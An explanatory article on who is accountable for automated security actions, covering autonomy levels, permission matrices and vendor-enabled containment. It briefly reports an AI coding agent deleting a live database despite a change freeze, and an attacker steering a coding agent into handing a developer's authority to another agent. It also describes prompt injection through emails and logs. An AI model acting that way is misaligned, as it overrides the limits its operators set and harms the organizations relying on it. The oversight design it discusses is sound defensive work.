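# Human accountability for automated security actions

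## The three decisions behind an automated security action

An *automated security action* is any change that security software makes to a system, an account or a network without a person approving that particular change. The software might cut an infected laptop off from the network, block traffic from an address, disable a user's account or install an update on thousands of machines. Organizations rely on these actions because attackers move fast, often at night, and because the volume of work would otherwise overwhelm the people who respond. Since nobody approved the individual action, finding out who is accountable when it is wrong requires looking at what people decided beforehand and what they check afterwards.

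### A lockout at 3 a.m.

At a hypothetical company with 2,000 employees, someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account at 3 a.m. after four wrong passwords, from a country where the clerk has never worked. Software disables the account within seconds.

The company has a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches its systems for attacks and responds to them. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) describe how such teams moved from reading logs by hand to using *playbooks*, prewritten sequences of response steps that software can run. The company's playbook disables the account, ends its open sessions, opens a ticket and messages the analyst on duty. The first two steps are *containment*, which limits an attack in progress but does not repair the damage.

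If a thief had bought the clerk's password, the playbook worked as intended. But if the clerk was travelling and mistyped her password on a phone, the detection was a *false positive*, which is harmless activity that a detection system treats as an attack. She now cannot send the payroll file that the bank needs by 6 a.m. False positives are common, but nobody has a good figure for how common. Mohsin and colleagues cite older studies that put them at 80, 90 and even 99 percent of alerts, which is too wide a range to use for planning.

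### Enabling, limiting and reviewing

The *enabling function* is the human role that decides whether software may take a class of action on its own, and that may withdraw the permission. An action class is a kind of action that someone authorizes as a whole, in this case "disable an employee's account after a high-risk sign-in". Months before the lockout, the head of security would have weighed the risk of giving a thief hours of access to the payroll system against the nuisance of locking out an honest employee. If he had refused permission, the analyst on duty would have received a message and decided herself whether to disable the account.

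The *parameter function* is the role that sets the limits on a permitted action. These limits are confidence thresholds, excluded assets, maximum numbers, times and duration. Bad limits can cause a wrong lockout even when the permission is sensible. At the invented company, the SOC manager might require a risk score of 90 out of 100, exclude the emergency administrator accounts, and cap lockouts at ten an hour so that one faulty detection rule cannot shut out the whole workforce. If she had also excluded payroll staff on the night before payday, or sent those cases to a person, the clerk would have kept access to her account.

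The *review function* starts once the action has taken effect. The reviewer examines what the actions did, has errors reversed, and reports whether the permission should stand. Some of this work is urgent, such as reaching the clerk, establishing that the sign-in was hers and restoring the account before 6 a.m. The rest takes weeks, because going back to the head of security requires a pattern of errors, such as forty wrong lockouts out of fifty, rather than a single accident. A good reviewer also looks for the opposite error, such as a thief whose sign-in scored 85 and was allowed.

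None of this is unique to security. ISO/IEC's *Governance of IT for the organization* (2024), an international standard mainly for governing bodies, defines monitoring as review that is a basis for decisions and adjustments. By that definition, a weekly report that could never lead to a change in a threshold would not count as monitoring.

### Who holds a function, and what the holder owes

Each function is a role that different people may hold over time. When the head of security leaves, his successor takes over the permission and the duty to withdraw it if the results are bad. One person may hold two functions, or all three in a small firm, although a reviewer who also set the limits is checking her own work. The company needs to be able to say who held each function on any given night.

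Sources differ on whether accountability must rest with a particular person. The *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a table for recording who authorized what, ties accountability to the role so that it survives a change of staff. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a person with defined authority whom others can question afterwards, and rejects a "committee, function, or title". A record can meet both demands by giving the role, the name and the date on which the name last changed. It needs both the role and the name because the post may be vacant or the named person may have resigned.

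A person is *accountable* for an action when she must explain it and answer for its results, whoever or whatever carried it out. Software performed the lockout, and an engineer may have typed in the settings, but neither fact determines who owes the clerk an explanation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, recounts a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. The vendor's chief executive answered for it in public. TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security-software vendor Splunk, makes the same point about SOCs, saying that boards and regulators will question the organization, and in most cases its chief information security officer.

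Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability from accountability. A record with a name in it can supply answerability, but accountability requires that the explanation can lead to a correction, a change in the institution or, where warranted, a sanction. If the head of security explains the lockout fully but the playbook runs unchanged the next night whatever he said, he has been answerable but not accountable.

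Legal liability is a third matter. A court or regulator can make a liable party pay or accept a penalty, and that party is often the company rather than any of its staff. *Accountability without liability* is therefore common. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that the owner of an autonomous AI system may escape liability by arguing that they neither directly controlled nor foresaw the decision. Whatever its merits in court, that argument doesn't excuse the head of security within the company, because he is accountable for choosing to let software act on sign-ins he would never see.

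The login that the software uses can make it unclear who is accountable. *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs from the AI company Anthropic, treats the person at the keyboard as clearly accountable for what happens under her credentials. Accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses her delegated identity in systems she is not watching. If the playbook runs under an analyst's administrator login, the log will show that she disabled the payroll account at 3 a.m., even though she was asleep.

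### From approving an action to setting its limits

Ghanem grades the independence of security software in five levels, adapting an older scale from human-factors research. Applied to the payroll account, they look like this:

| Level | What happens after the suspicious sign-in |
|---|---|
| L0, manual | An analyst reads the log and disables the account herself. |
| L1, advisory | Software recommends a lockout; the analyst decides and acts. |
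| L2, approved | Software prepares the lockout and carries it out once the analyst approves. |
| L3, bounded | Software disables the account at once, within limits that people set beforehand; a person can halt it and audits a sample later. |
| L4, full | Software disables the account; people learn of it afterwards or not at all. |

The most important step is from L2 to L3. At L2 a person approves this particular lockout of this clerk, which is known as *per-action approval*. At L3 nobody approves it individually, because someone approved all lockouts of that kind months earlier. Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are about which of these two levels people mean. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) draws the same line between levels A2 and A3 of its own scale, but notes that the scale is not a universal standard.

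*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of automated IT operations, sets a system's level by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. An AI assistant that investigates an entire intrusion and then writes a recommendation is therefore at L1, while a ten-line rule that disables accounts within fixed limits, and so can lock out the payroll clerk, is at L3.

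Mohsin and colleagues try to put autonomy into a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the λs are weights. Human involvement is H = 1 − A. If the lockout has a complexity of 0.2, a risk of 0.4, trust of 0.8 and weights of 0.5, A is 0.94 and H is 0.06. But once trust reaches 1, the formula gives any task full autonomy, however risky. H also leaves out the work people do before and after the action. The same paper gives analysts governance, audit and policy duties at its highest level of autonomy, where H is close to zero. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has a better description, in which control moves from supervision at runtime to governance up front as autonomy rises.

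Under Ghanem's rule, L3 is acceptable if the action is easy to undo or has a check independent of the acting software, and if the time for acting is shorter than a competent person needs for review. The clerk's lockout passes because an administrator can restore the account in a minute and a thief could do a lot of damage within five minutes. Locking an account that keeps a production line running might fail, since a wrong lockout would do great harm, and Ghanem would then keep a person's approval wherever there is time for it. He also asks whether an adversary can shape the inputs. Here, anybody who learns the lockout rule can lock out staff by typing wrong passwords on purpose, which is another reason for the cap of ten lockouts an hour.

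A single SOC can use several levels at once. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) presents a design for a SOC with AI agents in which reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, runs automatically after a second software component has checked the reasoning. A higher tier of commands runs only after an analyst presses a button.

### Operator, supervisor, accountable owner

Ghanem divides human oversight into three roles with different authority, timescales and competence, and objects to treating "the human" as a single role. The *operator* performs or approves individual actions at L0 to L2, and needs skill at the task and enough time for each decision. The *supervisor* monitors L3 actions as they run, can veto or halt them, and audits samples afterwards, which requires an overview of the whole pipeline more than detailed knowledge of any one item. The *accountable owner* decides, on the timescale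 of policy, which actions may reach L3 or L4, accepts the remaining risk, and answers for outcomes at every level.

The operator has nothing to do on the night of the lockout and performs none of the three functions. The accountable owner performs the enabling function. The supervisor and the owner share the review function. The supervisor audits, and the owner decides whether the risk is still worth taking.

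The parameter function is harder to match to one of Ghanem's roles. He describes the supervisor as defining and tuning the limits within policy, but in his tables the accountable owner sets them. If the SOC manager and the head of security each think the other is responsible for the cap on lockouts, nobody will change it when the company doubles in size. This is a good reason to make setting limits a separate function with its own holder. Ghanem's scheme is stronger in one respect, because he requires the accountable owner to be organizationally independent of the team that builds or runs the models, while the three functions as defined would let one person hold them all.

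The paper reports no experiment and supports its roles by argument. Part of the argument is that people must still decide what the system is meant to do, answer for its conduct, and be able to halt it. Ghanem points out that none of this requires anyone to approve individual actions.

### What it costs to approve everything

Per-action approval is probably the safe choice for a handful of actions a day, but it becomes hard to staff at higher volumes. If software at the invented company proposes 400 actions a day and an analyst needs five minutes to check each one, the checks take 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, every day. That would fill the eight-hour shifts of more than four analysts.

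The delay is a bigger problem than the wages. Spread evenly, 400 proposals a day come to almost 17 an hour, and one analyst can clear 12. If she starts at 10 p.m. with an empty queue, by 3 a.m. some 23 proposals are ahead of the payroll lockout, and she reaches it shortly before 5. By then a thief would have had the account for about two hours, with time to spread to other systems. She could take urgent cases first, but then she would depend on the software's ranking to identify them. She could also work faster, but to keep up she would have to spend no more than 3.6 minutes on each proposal, and an approval she gives mainly to keep the queue moving is worth little.

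These numbers are made up, but 400 proposed actions is not unrealistic. Mohsin and colleagues repeat an older figure of 4,484 alerts a day per SOC team, 67 percent of which were ignored. Alerts are not the same as proposed actions, but 400 actions would be only one for every eleven alerts.

At L3 the same company could have an analyst audit one action in ten, which would take three hours and twenty minutes a day. But a wrong lockout would then take effect before anyone had looked at it, and the clerk would stay locked out until someone did. Ghanem hypothesizes that at high volume, auditing a sample of well-bounded actions will catch more errors than approving each one, and he says what would refute this. Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis in that form, though experiments on people supervising automation are relevant.

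### Orphaned actions

Moving from L2 to L3 replaces one visible approval with three less visible duties, which can easily be left without a holder. An *orphaned action* is an automated action for which at least one of the three functions has no current holder. This is a working label, not a standard term. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal paper, uses "Orphan AI" differently, for a hypothetical system that sets up its own company beyond its parent's control.

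A current holder is someone who knows the job is theirs and has the access, authority and time to do it. An orphaned action can still be correct. The 3 a.m. lockout might stop a real thief at a company where nobody has reviewed a lockout in years. A wrong lockout with three attentive holders is not orphaned, and they can fix the error. An action can become orphaned in five ways.

- The class was on by default. The vendor shipped the product with lockouts enabled, and nobody at the company ever decided to allow them.

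- The role-holder left. The head of security resigned in the spring, no one inherited the permission, and the playbook went on running. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same thing in AI agents, which store an instruction without its purpose and keep following it after the person who gave it has moved on. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82 percent of organizations had discovered unapproved agents at work on their systems, while only a fifth had any procedure for shutting old agents down. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and they advise reading it as rough. Time-limited delegation of the kind that *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes would at least have made the permission lapse.

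- Nobody revisited inherited limits. Someone chose the threshold of 90 when the company had 300 employees in one building. It now has 2,000, many of whom travel, and the current SOC manager has never thought of the number as hers to change.

- No one reads the results. The tickets go to a mailbox that nobody opens. Locked-out employees ring the help desk, which restores their accounts and never tells the SOC, so that people correct every error and nobody counts them.

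- Each of two organizations assumed that the other was responsible. The company pays an outside provider to watch its systems at night. The provider takes the lockout rules to be the customer's, and the customer supposes that the provider reviews them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains how this can arise without anyone being careless: the authority to act on someone's behalf and the power to shut the system down may sit with different parties, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators would place responsibility on whoever deploys an agent, not on the vendor of the model, and that practitioners doubt whether deployers can keep watch over every agent they run. *SecODD* (2026), a framework for automated cyber defense, writes out separate duties for the deploying organization, the vendor and the managed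 provider, so that each can see which ones are its own.

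## A table that records who authorized what

Actions often become orphaned because nobody wrote down who had allowed them. Without a record, a team has to work out what its software may do from tool settings, old instructions and the memory of whoever set things up. The Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), by security specialist Lenny Zeltser, is a table for keeping that record. Zeltser summarized the design for SANS, a security-training organization, and offers a full guide with a blank template. In a 2026 SANS survey that he cites, 41 percent of organizations reported using generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and another 39 percent reported using it informally with no policy.

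Zeltser wrote the matrix for AI agents, but it would work just as well for the simple playbook that locked out the payroll clerk.

### What a row contains

Each row covers one workflow. Zeltser recommends a row wherever a mistake by the software would be costly or hard to reverse, including workflows in which a person still approves every action. The lockout at the invented company might look like this:

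| Column | What goes in it | The payroll lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | A name, and the event that starts the work | Account lockout, after a high-risk sign-in |
| Autonomy by action class | A level from L0 to L4 for each kind of action, with its limits | Read L4; Write L3 (disables an account at a score of 90 or more, up to ten an hour) |
| Accountable person | The name and title of whoever answers for the actions | The head of security |
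| Gate | Who approves in advance, overrides or rolls back | The help desk restores accounts; an analyst audits one lockout in ten |
| Residual risk and safeguard | The harm that remains possible, and what limits it | A clerk misses the bank's deadline; the analyst on duty gets a message about each lockout |
| Reevaluation trigger and expiration | Events that reopen the decision, and the date on which the row lapses | Five wrong lockouts in a quarter; lapses after six months |

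The accountable person has to explain mistakes, and only she may renew, raise or lower the permission. Other people may run the workflow from day to day.

The table has no column for the person who sets an action's limits. At the invented company, the head of security allowed lockouts and the SOC manager chose the score of 90, but the score is in the autonomy cell and one person is accountable for the whole row. Unless the company adds a second name, that person holds both the parameter function (setting the limits) and the enabling function (allowing the action).

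### Five classes of action

Zeltser sorts an agent's actions into five classes and gives each its own level, because mistakes in each class have different consequences. A *Read* queries logs, tickets or mailboxes. A mistaken read changes nothing, though it can expose sensitive data. A *Send* is any communication beyond the team that runs the agent, and nobody can unsend a message. A *Spend* commits money, credits or cloud capacity, and an agent can use up a budget before anyone checks.

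The other two classes, *Write* and *Delete*, are harder to tell apart. An action is a *Write* if the agent could undo every change the action makes inside the target system, working in that same system with the authority it already has. Otherwise, the action is a *Delete*. Restoring from a backup doesn't count as undoing, because someone had to save the copy beforehand.

Isolating a machine is a Write by this test, because the agent only cuts the machine off from the network and can reconnect it through the same product. Killing a process (a running program) is a Delete, even if the program was only a stuck web server. The server will start again, but whatever it held in memory is gone. If an intruder planted the program, that memory may be the only evidence of what the intruder did. A company might therefore let an agent kill processes without approval in a workflow that restarts stuck services,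 but require approval in one that handles suspected intrusions.

Quarantining a file also counts as a Delete, even though a quarantine is meant to keep the file. Zeltser's reason is that quarantine is a safeguard that can fail. The product might purge its stored copies after a set number of days, or somebody might have misconfigured it. If a safeguard could change an action's class, any team could relabel a dangerous action by adding a recovery step, and the row would no longer show what the agent may do.

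An earlier scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, groups creating, modifying and deleting data under "write". Zeltser separates modifying from deleting, which is useful in one of his sample rows, on clearing out old firewall rules. The agent may switch off a rule unused for 90 days (a Write at L3), but an engineer must approve each permanent removal (a Delete at L2).

The payroll lockout playbook disables the clerk's account, which is a Write, but it also ends her open sessions. She can start a new session but nobody can restore an ended one, so on a strict reading this step is a Delete. When one command combines operations from several classes, Zeltser applies the lowest of their levels. If the company held Delete at L2, the entire lockout would wait for an analyst. To avoid that, the head of security would have to grant that Delete at L3, or split the playbook so that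 the account is disabled at once and the sessions end on approval.

### Which actions still need approval

Actions of the same class can have different levels, which Zeltser sets using two measures: the *blast radius*, meaning how much damage a wrong action could do, and *reversibility*, meaning whether someone can undo it faster than the damage spreads. If nobody can undo an action that fast, a person should approve it in advance each time. A company can often make an action more reversible. For example, if an agent moves phishing emails to a recoverable quarantine, an administrator can restore a message removed by mistake, so the agent can handle routine removals alone. The company can then reasonably allow the removal at L3, even though it is still a Delete.

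Isolation shows why the company needs both the class and the two measures. SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* points out that the business consequences of isolating a production host, a machine that runs live business services, may be irreversible. An agent can reconnect a web shop's server in a minute, but the customers who found the shop closed have bought elsewhere. Isolation is still a Write under Zeltser's test, which is based only on the state of the system. It would therefore be a mistake to let every Write run without a person's approval, and Zeltser's own sample row requires that approval for isolating any server.

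Limits also need to be checked for the total effect they allow. OpenAI, in guidance on securing agents, uses the term *maximum completed effect* for the most consequential outcome that an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. At the invented company, a cap of ten lockouts an hour permits 80 between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Under the limit in Zeltser's sample, which is five workstations per incident, the agent could isolate 200 workstations in one night if a faulty detection rule opened 40 incidents. A nightly cap, after which the agent must stop and call someone, would limit the total in both cases.

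Approval at the end of a workflow can also come too late. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts a reply. Requiring approval before the reply goes out controls what is sent, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records. Zeltser recommends narrowing what the agent may read.

He is stricter where the agent reads material that outsiders can write. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, a technique called *prompt injection*, and the agent may follow them. There he would keep every class of action where mistakes are damaging or irreversible at L2 or lower, or tighten its limits. The rule arguably applies to isolation too, because an intruder who controls a laptop can write text into the logs that an agent reads.

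### Isolating a machine, stage by stage

Zeltser's most detailed sample row covers isolating *endpoints*, which are machines such as laptops, workstations and servers. It illustrates how permission might grow and shrink. All the values in his sample rows are invented.

Isolation starts at L2. The agent reads whatever it needs on its own and proposes an isolation, which an analyst approves or refuses. Isolating any server, or more than five workstations, needs approval from the *incident response lead*, the person in charge of handling a serious attack. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the SOC manager may promote the agent to L3. It then isolates machines immediately if the detection is high-confidence and the incident involves no more than five workstations. A server or a sixth workstation still needs the lead's approval. Two false isolations in a quarter are the signal to return to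 approving each one.

| Stage | Enabling function | Parameter function | Review function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each isolation | The SOC manager lets the agent propose isolations; an analyst decides each one | The SOC manager sets the point at which the incident response lead must approve | The help desk releases wrongly isolated machines; the SOC manager judges the quarter's record |
| Isolation within limits | The SOC manager grants the promotion | The SOC manager sets the confidence level and the maximum of five workstations | The on-call lead gets a page for every isolation; the help desk releases machines; the SOC manager judges the record |
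| Return to approval | The SOC manager withdraws the promotion | The SOC manager decides what record would justify another promotion | The SOC manager has the false isolations examined |

Only the middle stage involves automated security actions as defined here, since a person approves each isolation in the other two. The row needs rewriting at that stage because Zeltser asks companies to record who reviews actions that nobody checks beforehand, and how often. The sample row describes the first stage and lists nobody who counts false isolations. If the help desk releases a machine in minutes and tells no one, the manager will never learn that the agent has made its second mistake.

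The row lists the SOC manager as the accountable person, with the on-call incident response lead taking over after hours. It doesn't specify whether the lead may withdraw the permission overnight or must wait for the manager. This gap is easy to fill in advance but would cause trouble if discovered while an agent was isolating the wrong machines.

The reason to promote the agent is speed. CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* reports figures from the security company CrowdStrike on *breakout time*, the time an attacker takes to move from one compromised machine to another. The average for cybercriminals in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. An analyst who needs five minutes for a check can beat the average if she starts promptly, but is unlikely to if there is a queue, and she cannot beat the fastest case.

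Three months of accurate isolations may not be good evidence for promoting the agent, because an analyst was refusing the proposals that looked wrong to her. Suppose the agent proposes 60 isolations, she refuses 15, and the other 45 are all correct. The record of completed isolations is perfect, but a quarter of the agent's proposals were bad, and after promotion nobody would be there to refuse them. The sample row does not specify whether refused proposals count. They should, at least for the high-confidence detections on which the agent would later act alone.

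If an agent isolates 20 machines without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 300 machines without an error, the upper bound is 1 percent, so a small company would do better to wait for a set number of isolations than for a set number of months. The signal for demotion also ignores volume. A company with one wrong isolation out of ten keeps its automation at an error rate of 10 percent, while a company with two wrong out of a thousand has to reconsider it at 0.2 percent.

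Demotion is not automatic either. A trigger event reopens the decision, but the agent goes on isolating machines until the accountable person decides to demote it and has someone change the settings. Zeltser reserves promotion for the accountable person, but a company could sensibly let a demotion take effect at once, since a wrong demotion causes only some delay and extra work until she reverses it.

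### Permissions that lapse

Triggers work only if somebody notices the event, so Zeltser gives every row an expiration date, when all its permissions come up for renewal together. If the accountable person does not renew the row, every grant above L2 drops to L2. The workflow keeps running, but a person has to approve each action that the agent used to take alone. He intends the extra work to push the accountable person to renew the row promptly, change it, or end the agent's part in the workflow.

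The idea of an expiry date comes from ordinary security practice, in which departments grant policy exceptions for a limited time. Zeltser suggests matching the default period to an existing company cycle, such as the annual policy review, and choosing a shorter one where a mistake could do more damage. In the sample row on firewall rules, the authorization lapses after six months. The company should revisit the decision sooner if the AI model changes significantly, because the permission was based on the old model.

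Expiration works well when a role-holder leaves. If the head of security resigns in the spring and nobody inherits the lockout permission, the row expires on its date and the analysts take over lockouts again. With a one-year period, though, the permission may still run for most of a year without a holder. Expiration also helps with inherited limits, because the new SOC manager must look at the score of 90 before she can renew it. But she can renew it without thinking about the number, and she probably will if she has 30 rows to renew in an afternoon.

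An expiry date can't end a permission that was never entered in the table. For example, a vendor may have shipped a product with lockouts switched on without anybody at the company knowing. The *Auto-Remediation Risk Register*, a template for automated repairs in IT systems, lists exclusions alongside the actions that automation may take. A company that prohibited any automated action without a row in the table would have a reason to search for products that act without one.

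The fallback to approval also creates problems. Reads drop to L2 along with everything else, so an agent that runs 30 queries on each alert would need 30 approvals before it could propose an isolation. Someone must also be available to give them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its guidance on running agents that a change waiting several days for an absent approver risks being bypassed or dropped. It recommends passing higher-risk changes to a backup approver and approving low-risk changes automatically after a time. If a SOC treated isolations as low-risk and approved them this way, the lapsed permission would come back into force whenever an analyst was slow to answer, so a named deputy would be safer.

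### When the settings differ from the record

A company can have a complete and up-to-date matrix that its software ignores. Zeltser proposes five metrics to show whether the practice works:

- Overdue renewals. An expired row that nobody has reevaluated means either that analysts have been approving everything for longer than anyone intended, or that nobody enforced the drop to L2.

- Time from trigger to enforced change. This has two parts, the delay before someone reopens the decision and the delay before someone changes the settings. Zeltser thinks a lag of days may be tolerable, depending on the possible damage, but that a lag of a quarter means nobody enforced the change.

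- Renewals without evidence, in which the accountable person extended a permission and recorded nothing about the agent's performance.

- Drift between the recorded grant and the enforced permission.

- Incidents that the company traces to an action under a recorded grant. After each one the accountable person asks whether she misjudged the risk, whether the safeguard failed, or whether a harm that she had knowingly accepted came to pass.

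Drift is the most important of these metrics, because a company can learn little about its software from the other four if the settings do not match the table. Suppose the table lists isolation as L2, but the product's settings let the agent isolate machines immediately. The agent is then isolating machines without anyone's authorization, and the SOC manager, who believes an analyst checks each case, has no reason to look. The opposite error is less dramatic but matters during an attack, when the manager may expect the agent to isolate an infected laptop at 3 a.m. while the agent is waiting for approval.

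Zeltser has the matrix's owner, such as the chief information security officer (CISO), compare a sample of rows with the settings at each recurring review. Sampling makes sense for a long table, but a company could have a script check every setting daily for the few rows that allow an agent to act alone.

Some products cannot enforce the row. According to Zeltser, few of the products that agents connect to can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run freely. Microsoft's Outlook has a separate permission for sending mail. Google's Gmail also has a send-only permission, but its broader permissions combine sending with reading. Where the settings fall short, he advises companies to add a manual check and record the remaining harm. If neither the tool nor a manual check can enforce the grant, he advises lowering it to a level they can enforce.

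That advice is sound, but it can be hard to follow. Some products might offer only two choices for isolation, automatic or off. No manual check can come before an action that takes effect within seconds, so L2 is unavailable, and the company would have to switch the automation off and let analysts isolate machines themselves. Expiration has the same problem. If the product cannot switch from automatic isolation to approval when the row lapses, Zeltser advises the company to record the gap and the manual check that limits it. The agent may then keep isolating machines under an expired permission, which leaves the action as orphaned as it would have been without an expiration date. The company could give the agent login credentials that expire with the row, but the agent would then stop working entirely instead of waiting for approval.

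Agents that work in several workflows, or with one another, can also get around the record. If an agent may delete records without approval in one workflow but needs approval in another, a single login with both sets of permissions lets it delete without approval in both. Zeltser recommends giving the agent a separate identity for each workflow and not letting it choose which one to use. His rule for agents that work together is that delegation cannot expand authority, so an agent that may draft messages but not send them does not gain the right to send by passing the draft to an agent that has it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a case in which an attacker got a coding agent to pass a developer's authority to a separate agent. Separate identities would not prevent this, since each agent stays within its own permissions. The system that connects the agents has to check what the requesting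 agent was allowed to do.

The guide reports no trial of the matrix, and no organization appears to have published results from using it. The five metrics would be a natural way to produce such results. For now, the case for the design rests on argument and on older practices it borrows, such as setting expiry dates for exceptions and having doctors perform procedures under supervision before they do them alone.

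### The Standing Authority Matrix

Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix is a simpler table for the same purpose. It is part of *The Day-Zero Normal*, a brief for security chiefs that Fuller wrote in April 2026 in response to Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Cyber Builders' *Your Security Program Is Not Mythos-Ready. Here’s How to Fix That* identifies Fuller as vice president of information security at a Fortune 500 company.

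According to Zeltser, Fuller's table holds only actions that are "small and reversible by design". It names an approver for each action and gives a *rollback path*, the written steps for undoing it. Actions in the table run automatically, and all others wait for a person. Zeltser says the two men arrived at the approach independently.

In *Made a thing about Mythos and what companies need to do*, Fuller, posting as mubix, promised a matrix that a company's general counsel and chief information officer "will actually sign". Their signatures would let the SOC handle "the boring 80%" of incidents automatically, without waking a director at night. Fuller gives no basis for the 80 percent, so it is best read as a practitioner's guess.

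Fuller's table is easier to use in an emergency, because a team only has to check whether the action is on the list. Zeltser's also covers actions that people still approve, so it can show an agent's progress from one level to the next. Fuller's rollback path is a stronger requirement than anything in Zeltser's columns, which require a company to name who can undo an action but not to write down how. The biggest difference is who signs. The general counsel and the chief information officer usually sit outside the SOC, so if they sign, the people who enable the actions aren't the ones whose work becomes easier.

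The Stack reports that a 2026 paper from a group including security leaders Jen Easterly and Phil Venables also advises companies to pre-authorize containment actions. But MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) objects that cyberattacks have always been automated and that proactive defense beats reactive AI. If that is right, a company should spend more on making its machines hard to break into and may need fewer automatic actions, though it would still need to know who had authorized the ones it kept.

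### Who checks the accountable person

In Zeltser's design, one person grants the permission, sets its limits and judges whether the results justify renewing it. In the isolation row, this is the SOC manager, whose team no longer has to approve isolations at night once the agent is promoted. This gives her an interest in finding the agent's record good enough. She also has a reason to be strict, since she will answer for any machine the agent wrongly isolates, but the two interests may not balance. Ghanem requires the accountable owner to be independent of the team that runs the system, which would rule out this arrangement.

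The matrix itself has an owner, who provides a partial check by regularly reviewing the rows and reopening any whose trigger conditions have occurred. If the owner is the CISO, someone above the SOC manager will see a renewal without evidence. Companies that want more oversight can also open the matrix to independent reviewers such as internal audit, but Zeltser leaves this optional.

An internal auditor could check whether the company followed its own table. She could compare the rows with the settings, check that each renewal cites a record, and find out whether a second false isolation in March led to any decision in April. She would find it harder to judge whether two false isolations was the right threshold, or five workstations the right limit, because she may lack the SOC manager's knowledge of the business and of attacks.

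The auditor also depends on the SOC's records. Whether an isolation was false is sometimes a matter of opinion, as when a laptop's suspicious program turned out to be an administrator's own tool. If the SOC's analysts decide such cases, their judgments affect how many errors she finds. The help desk or the department that lost use of the machine could record its own judgment of each isolation, giving her something to compare with the SOC's count.

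An annual audit would also come too late to prevent harm from a permission that went wrong in the second month. The remedy would be better if the auditor, or the CISO as owner of the matrix, could return a grant to L2 without the SOC manager's consent. The manager could then argue for restoring it, and someone else would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

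## Containment switched on by a vendor or a contract

A company can enter a permission in a matrix only if someone there knows about it. Automated containment often comes with another purchase, such as a software license or a contract for an outside firm to respond to attacks. Microsoft sells a widely used example of the first, and the British security company Sophos sells an example of the second.

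Microsoft's version is *automatic attack disruption*, a feature of its Defender security products that contains machines and accounts during an attack. Microsoft includes it in more than a dozen kinds of subscription, some of which companies buy largely for email and office software.

### How Defender decides to contain something

Microsoft says Defender works in three stages. It first correlates signals from machines, accounts, email, collaboration tools and cloud applications, and groups those that seem to belong to one attack into a single incident. It then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and finally contains them. For example, four wrong passwords from an unfamiliar country might not be enough for Defender to act against a payroll clerk's account, but it might act if someone then signed in and, minutes later, added a mailbox rule hiding messages from the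 bank.

Defender can disable a user's account in the company's directory, which stops the user from signing in. The narrower *user containment* leaves the account enabled, but machines protected by Defender limit its logins, file access and network connections. *Device containment* blocks traffic to and from a suspicious machine. A newer action, which Microsoft still labels a preview, temporarily isolates a compromised workstation from almost everything except security services.

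Microsoft claims a confidence level of at least 99 percent for containment, based on production data. Confidence here means *precision*, the share of detections that are real attacks, so at 99 percent one detection in a hundred is wrong. A company with ten containments a year would have roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one mistake in that year, if its error rate were typical of Microsoft's customers. Its rate may be higher if its administrators use unusual remote-control tools, because their work is more likely to be mistaken for an attack. Precision also doesn't account for attacks that Defender misses.

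Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually, and its experts review the results. But Microsoft both sets the standard and judges whether its own detections meet it, so the 99 percent is best read as a vendor's figure.

Microsoft's showcase for Defender's isolation feature is QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. Microsoft reports that Defender isolated a workstation there 128 seconds after the first serious alert, taking 102 seconds to reach a decision and 26 to carry it out. That would be faster than an analyst who needs five minutes for a check. However, this is one success that Microsoft chose to publish, and it doesn't show how often Defender isolates the wrong machine.

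### On until somebody objects

Microsoft calls attack disruption "built in" in its current overview. In an announcement of user containment, it described the capability as "on by default" and presented this as a benefit to small businesses without security expertise. Appel's practitioner's guide to the feature also describes it as enabled automatically. A company that installs Defender can therefore move straight to bounded automation (L3) without anyone there choosing it.

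Buying the product can reasonably be considered a choice to enable containment if the buyer knew about the feature and weighed a wrong lockout against a slow response. That argument is much less convincing if the chief information officer was renewing the office software. In that case, nobody at the company holds the enabling function, and every containment is an orphaned action.

A customer who doesn't want the feature has to ask Microsoft to turn it off. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* tells customers to open a support case and briefly explain their decision, after which they still receive the alerts but not the automated actions. This route is easy to miss. In *Disable Defender for Identity Automation*, a post on Microsoft's forum, mtcsb (2024) wanted a related Defender product to detect attacks without acting on them, but could find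 only a list for excluding users one at a time.

Most customers who want some control will use exclusions instead. A security administrator can exempt user accounts, groups of devices and network addresses. Microsoft generally advises against this, because an attacker can use an exempt account without being cut off. The company with the payroll clerk might still exempt its emergency administrator accounts, since losing them during an attack could lock out the people who have to end it.

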